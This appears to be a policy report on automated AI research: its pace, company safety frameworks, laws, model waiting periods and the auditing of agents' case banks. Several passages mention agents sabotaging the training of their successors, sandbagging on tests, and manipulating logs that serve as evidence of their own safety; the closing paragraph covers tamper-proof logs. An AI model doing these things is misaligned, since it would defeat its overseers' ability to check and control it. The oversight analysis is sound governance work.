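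In the equations, less duplication means a higher λ. Suppose λ rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A tenfold increase in research effort then makes progress 4.0 times as fast instead of 3.2 times. The returns r also rise by a fifth, so an r of 0.9 would become 1.08 and cross the threshold. Even a modest reduction in duplicated work could therefore have a large effect, but these values of λ are invented, and nobody has measured how a shared case bank affects λ. Human researchers already share papers and code, so the historical estimates of r include much of this benefit.

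The opposing argument is that reuse favours known methods. A retrieval system can only return what someone has already tried, and teams that retrieve the same successful case will tend to try similar things. Suppose the quality of each team's best idea varies with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten independent teams will, on average, be 1.54 above the mean. If shared cases make the teams' results correlate at 0.75, the best will be only 0.77 above the mean (1.54 × √0.25). The shared case bank has to improve the average idea by 0.77 to make up for the lost variety. A lucky result in the bank would also mislead all ten teams.

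There is some evidence of both effects. Qin and colleagues' agents used old programs to solve closely related tasks much faster, but Sonnet settled on a type of model from its notes and did worse than it did without them. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with agents working in parallel and finds that they often solve problems sooner but add less and less on harder ones. Those results do not test shared case banks. A company could test them by giving some teams access to the bank, keeping others separate, and comparing the speed and variety of their work.

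### Forecasts of rapid self-improvement

Forethought estimates that AI that could fully automate AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It thinks there is about a 60% chance that progress would then accelerate further, at least initially. The effect on overall AI progress is smaller because software accounts for only about half of it in Forethought's model. Over a full year, Forethought thinks AI could easily progress more than 3 times as fast and perhaps more than 10 times, but not 30 times without a major change in methods.

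The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the *AI 2027* scenario, gives a larger role to AI that chooses research directions better than any person. Such AI would get more from each experiment, which partly answers the objection that computing power is scarce. This ability also has the weakest evidence, given the two rejected papers and the poor results on choosing between research proposals.

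METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which persuaded some observers that self-improvement is close. Mowshowitz wrote that the result was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and that simple extrapolation would put full self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but according to Infobae it lacked confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its understanding of the possible obstacles several times during the investigation. Anthropic says fully autonomous self-improvement is avoidable but could arrive before most institutions are prepared.

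Futurist Ramez Naam considers a runaway process unlikely for now. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is much more pessimistic than Tadepalli's result, which is almost exactly at the threshold. Scarce computing power could explain a threefold difference, if Ho and Whitfill are right about how much it matters, and strong diminishing returns to parallel agents could explain much of the rest. Naam still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology.

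OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Such a system would not necessarily lead to explosive progress, since supervision and computing power could still limit the pace. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, and says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

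Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard advanced AI as transformative but expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly it transforms society. This claim is about AI's effects on society, so it could be true even if research inside AI companies accelerated sharply. But similar limits may apply within the companies. Suppose a new model takes six months of research and three months of safety testing, approval and release. Doubling the speed of research cuts the total from nine months to six, which makes the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. A company could shorten the other three months by testing less, so this limit depends partly on what the company and its regulators choose to do.

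### How earlier forecasts fared

Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so. Forecasts about research itself are harder to score. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI announced by that date that it had one, based on its own definition and measurements. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times, though the lower end of its range was 1.3.

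Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared other forecasts with OpenAI's records of everyday research. Between June and October, the length of task that agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's time horizon implied. METR's tests use tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while tasks inside a company are often less clearly defined.

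## Rules and oversight for automated AI research

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much research to give to agents and how closely to check that work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that describes dangerous levels of ability and the safeguards the company plans to have when its models reach them. Some laws now require such frameworks but leave most of the content to the companies.

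### Three definitions of dangerous automation

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the September 2025 levels in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. All three define dangerous research automation in two ways, by what agents can do and by how fast AI improves.

| Company and level | What agents can do | How fast AI improves |
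|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | No figure |
| OpenAI, Critical | Outperform human research scientists | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and likely to accelerate further |
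| Google DeepMind | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Substantially faster than in the past |

OpenAI polled 28 researchers, and nearly all preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. That choice closely resembles OpenAI's High level, so the company may be at or near this level, but such a small poll is weak evidence.

The companies also set very different thresholds for the speed of AI progress. A tripling of the pace would pass the figure in Anthropic's definition but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind's definition has no number.

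Anthropic counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years used to. In its example, more computing power and better algorithms together used to make training 9 times as effective each year, so doubled progress would mean making it 81 times (9²) as effective. The company's capabilities index has recently risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index rises in step with the logarithm of training effectiveness, training now becomes about 65 times (9^1.9) as effective each year, with an interval of 27 to about 470, so the true figure could be above or below the threshold of 81.

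To cross the threshold, the new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Anthropic also clarified in July that it has not crossed the threshold if AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or slowing. For example, if discoveries became hard enough to halve the pace and AI doubled it, the two effects would cancel out and the threshold would not be crossed, even if agents did most of the research. A separate threshold in the policy covers the risk that such agents could sabotage the training of their successors.

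Anthropic has no fixed test for whether it has reached its threshold. In February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that it had reached an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### What must follow, and who decides

Under its framework, OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never defines which safeguards would meet the Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, recommends safeguards to the company's leadership.

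OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra limited internal work because of a possible Critical finding, though for hacking rather than self-improvement. The evidence also added urgency to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic's original policy was stricter. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

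The current policy commits Anthropic to delay highly capable models under certain conditions. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards, it must delay until its own safeguards match theirs. If some competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards, neither commitment applies, although Anthropic says it may still choose to pause.

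The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. If their decision depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve it.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The models it must cover include any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An outside review is required only if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and its public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive has already approved the report, so a critical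 review might come too late to affect the decision.

Google DeepMind says that large internal deployments can pose a risk at advanced levels of research automation, and it has extended its approach to cover them, according to passages quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering. In April 2026, the company merged its rules on research automation with those on misalignment. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the revision as an improvement, but calls the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

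Outside checks on research automation have lagged behind those on other risks. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 lists external evaluators for biology, hacking and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), but none for self-improvement. METR studied Anthropic's pace from inside the company, but such access depends on company policy. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes this limit and reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

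### Whether MLE-bench can still provide evidence

Chan and colleagues released MLE-bench in 2024 and proposed it as a measure for OpenAI's framework. At the time, it was useful for ruling out a high level of automation, because a model that won medals in only 17% of competitions could hardly have replaced a research engineer.

Agents now win medals in up to 76% of MLE-bench competitions, so the benchmark can no longer show that the best models are below a dangerous level of capability. It also can't show that a model has reached that level, because its problems are ready-made, answers have leaked, and the scaffold has a large effect on scores. MLE-bench is still useful for checking small models and testing changes to an agent, but a decision under any of the three frameworks needs evidence from real research.

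### What the law requires for internal models

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models that companies use internally. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

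Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to manage severe risks throughout a model's life, including during development. It is less clear how the code applies to a model that a company never offers in Europe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules, has risk tiers for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has no separate tier for automated research, though loss of control could include some of the dangers.

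US federal policy focuses on model releases. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis by Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A model that a company keeps for its own research has no release date, so it would not trigger this access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), notes that a White House accord also supports measures similar to embedding evaluators, who are outside experts with much the same access as employees.

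Publishing a framework does not ensure that a company follows it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* argues that this is the main weakness of the existing laws, because they have no way to verify compliance in advance. It treats the laws' few specific standards as a smaller problem, since nobody yet knows which standards would be best.

### Two proposals for compulsory rules

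In September, OpenAI wrote that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had already described how this might work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would develop the measures of progress. Companies would share their results with CAISI, and CAISI-certified assessors would periodically check those results and the companies' internal models, security and monitoring. Companies would publish reports on how they track self-improvement, but could leave out trade secrets and sensitive details.

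OpenAI acknowledges that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises a related objection, that the blueprint lists duties that must be carried out in sequence and leaves their prerequisites unstated. For instance, reports can be compared only if they use common definitions, and even OpenAI's own figures on agent activity for August and October have different denominators. A disclosure rule would have to specify the definitions and denominators, the mix of tasks, and how to treat uncertain outcomes.

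Amodei's proposal, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail, would give regulators more power.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| When checks take place | Before public release, plus periodic outside assessments | Also when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally |
| Regulators' power | CAISI recommends safeguards, and the company decides | Regulators can block training, internal use or release |
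| Outside access | Certified assessors | Embedded evaluators at every frontier company |
| New models in AI research | No compulsory wait | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency can extend |
| State laws | Federal law replaces state rules on the same risks | States can set stricter rules |

OpenAI's plan would let a company release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, so a slow or underfunded agency would provide little protection. Under Amodei's plan, a regulator could delay safe models for too long. He would also have an agency set the levels of ability that need extra safeguards, but he doesn't suggest any levels himself.

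Neither proposal would bind companies in other countries. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, in a letter that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of Amodei's wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, its staff will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. They can still use it for alignment, security and other safety work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it should keep the cycle of AI improving AI from running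 out of control.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much waiting periods for new models would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

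Simple arithmetic shows why. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days sets the work back by

w × (1 − 1/k)

With k = 1.2, a 60-day wait loses 10 days and a 14-day wait loses 2.3. The total loss grows because every new frontier model brings another wait. A larger jump between models would also increase the loss from each wait. With k = 2, a 60-day wait would lose 30 days.

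Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and the company would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

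The AI Futures Project estimated that this six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. Much of the reason is probably that smaller-scale research at Anthropic and work at other companies continue. The estimate doesn't include any improvements in security or alignment, which could make the delay more useful.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes on behalf of the project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group wants an immediate pause in AI research and an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

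Both of Anthropic's measures are hard to verify from outside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company alone knows the original training date, decides when its safeguards are good enough, and draws the line between safety work and capabilities research. Anthropic's October filing to sell shares gives some independent reason to believe in the delay, because it had already mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. An embedded evaluator could check the 14-day wait by comparing records of the model's use with the purpose of each project.

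### The case bank as an object of audit

Rules about new models do not cover every way an agent can improve. An agent can get better by using a bank of stored knowledge while its model stays the same, as GPT-6.1 Sol did on image matching with Jin and colleagues' insights. A safety test of the model alone would miss this gain, and delaying the use of a new model would not stop the bank from growing. Evaluators therefore need to test an agent together with its bank.

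An auditor can read a case bank, unlike a model's weights, and so can trace a case to its source and correct or delete it. The citations in Jin and colleagues' library make this easier. If an agent follows bad advice about validation, an engineer can check whether the model-written advice misstates the original notebook or winner's report.

A citation shows where advice came from, but the advice may still be wrong. The winner of a competition, for example, may be mistaken about which trick made the difference, so important cases still need a rerun.

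In Jin and colleagues' library, an error in one competition insight may also affect the advice for the whole domain, so correcting it can mean changing several texts. At their average prices, replacing the competition insight and rewriting the domain advice would cost about $5.65 ($3.82 + $1.83), not counting the time to find the error. Some of the 16 general insights might need changes too.

Programs that agents have already written from the faulty case are harder to fix. Suppose agents adapt each faulty case into two new ones, and the fault survives every time. After three rounds, the bank holds 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 faulty cases, and deleting the original leaves 14. If each new case lists the cases that the agent retrieved while writing it, an auditor can find those 14 and test them. Without that list, the auditor has to search for similar code, which could miss the fault if an agent rewrote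 the code.

Deleting a case from an agent's case bank does not remove what the model learned from the same source in training, so the agent could repeat a mistake even after every copy of the case is deleted.

### Whether the agent relied on a case

An auditor cannot tell from reading a retrieved case whether it influenced the result. Stocker's reuse check, which looks for overlapping code, cannot show this either, because scripts can overlap by coincidence and an agent can take an idea from a case without copying its code.

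Running the agent again without the case is a better test of whether the case influenced a modelling choice. If the choice appears in nine of ten runs with the case and eight of ten without it, the agent probably did not need the case. If it appears in only one of the ten runs without the case, the case probably mattered. Twenty runs are affordable at a few dollars each, but not when each involves weeks of training, so companies would have to reserve this test for important decisions or use smaller experiments.

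Even if a case clearly changes an agent's results, the advice that an auditor reads in it may not be the cause. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, unrelated notes helped Sonnet as much as relevant ones. A third set of runs, with an unrelated case of the same length, would help to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of adding any case at all.

### Code and private data in a shared bank

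Guo and colleagues warn about the dangers of running code that DS-Agent generates and about the privacy of users' data. Both concerns are more serious when teams share a case bank. Other agents may adapt and run a stored script, so an unsafe command in it can reach computers other than the one where it was written. Engineers can limit the damage by running generated code in an isolated environment, with access only to the files and network connections it needs.

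A case can also contain confidential information. A task description may reveal what a company is trying to predict, and a script may include column names, file locations or sample values. If the agent puts the case in a prompt for a hosted model, the model's provider receives that information. Running a small model on a company's own computers, as Stocker intends, avoids this but does not stop one team from retrieving another team's private data. The case bank therefore needs its own access rules, and a request to delete someone's data has to cover cases that agents derived from that data.

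Agents also write to the case bank, so an audit has to cover what they add. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI-development work and have AI search them for security threats and other problems. These logs could include records of who added, changed or retrieved a case. But Anthropic warns in its policy that once research is highly automated, AI systems may produce much of the evidence about their own safety and may be able to manipulate it. Auditors would need original logs that the agents cannot alter, and people or separate systems to check a sample of cases against those logs.
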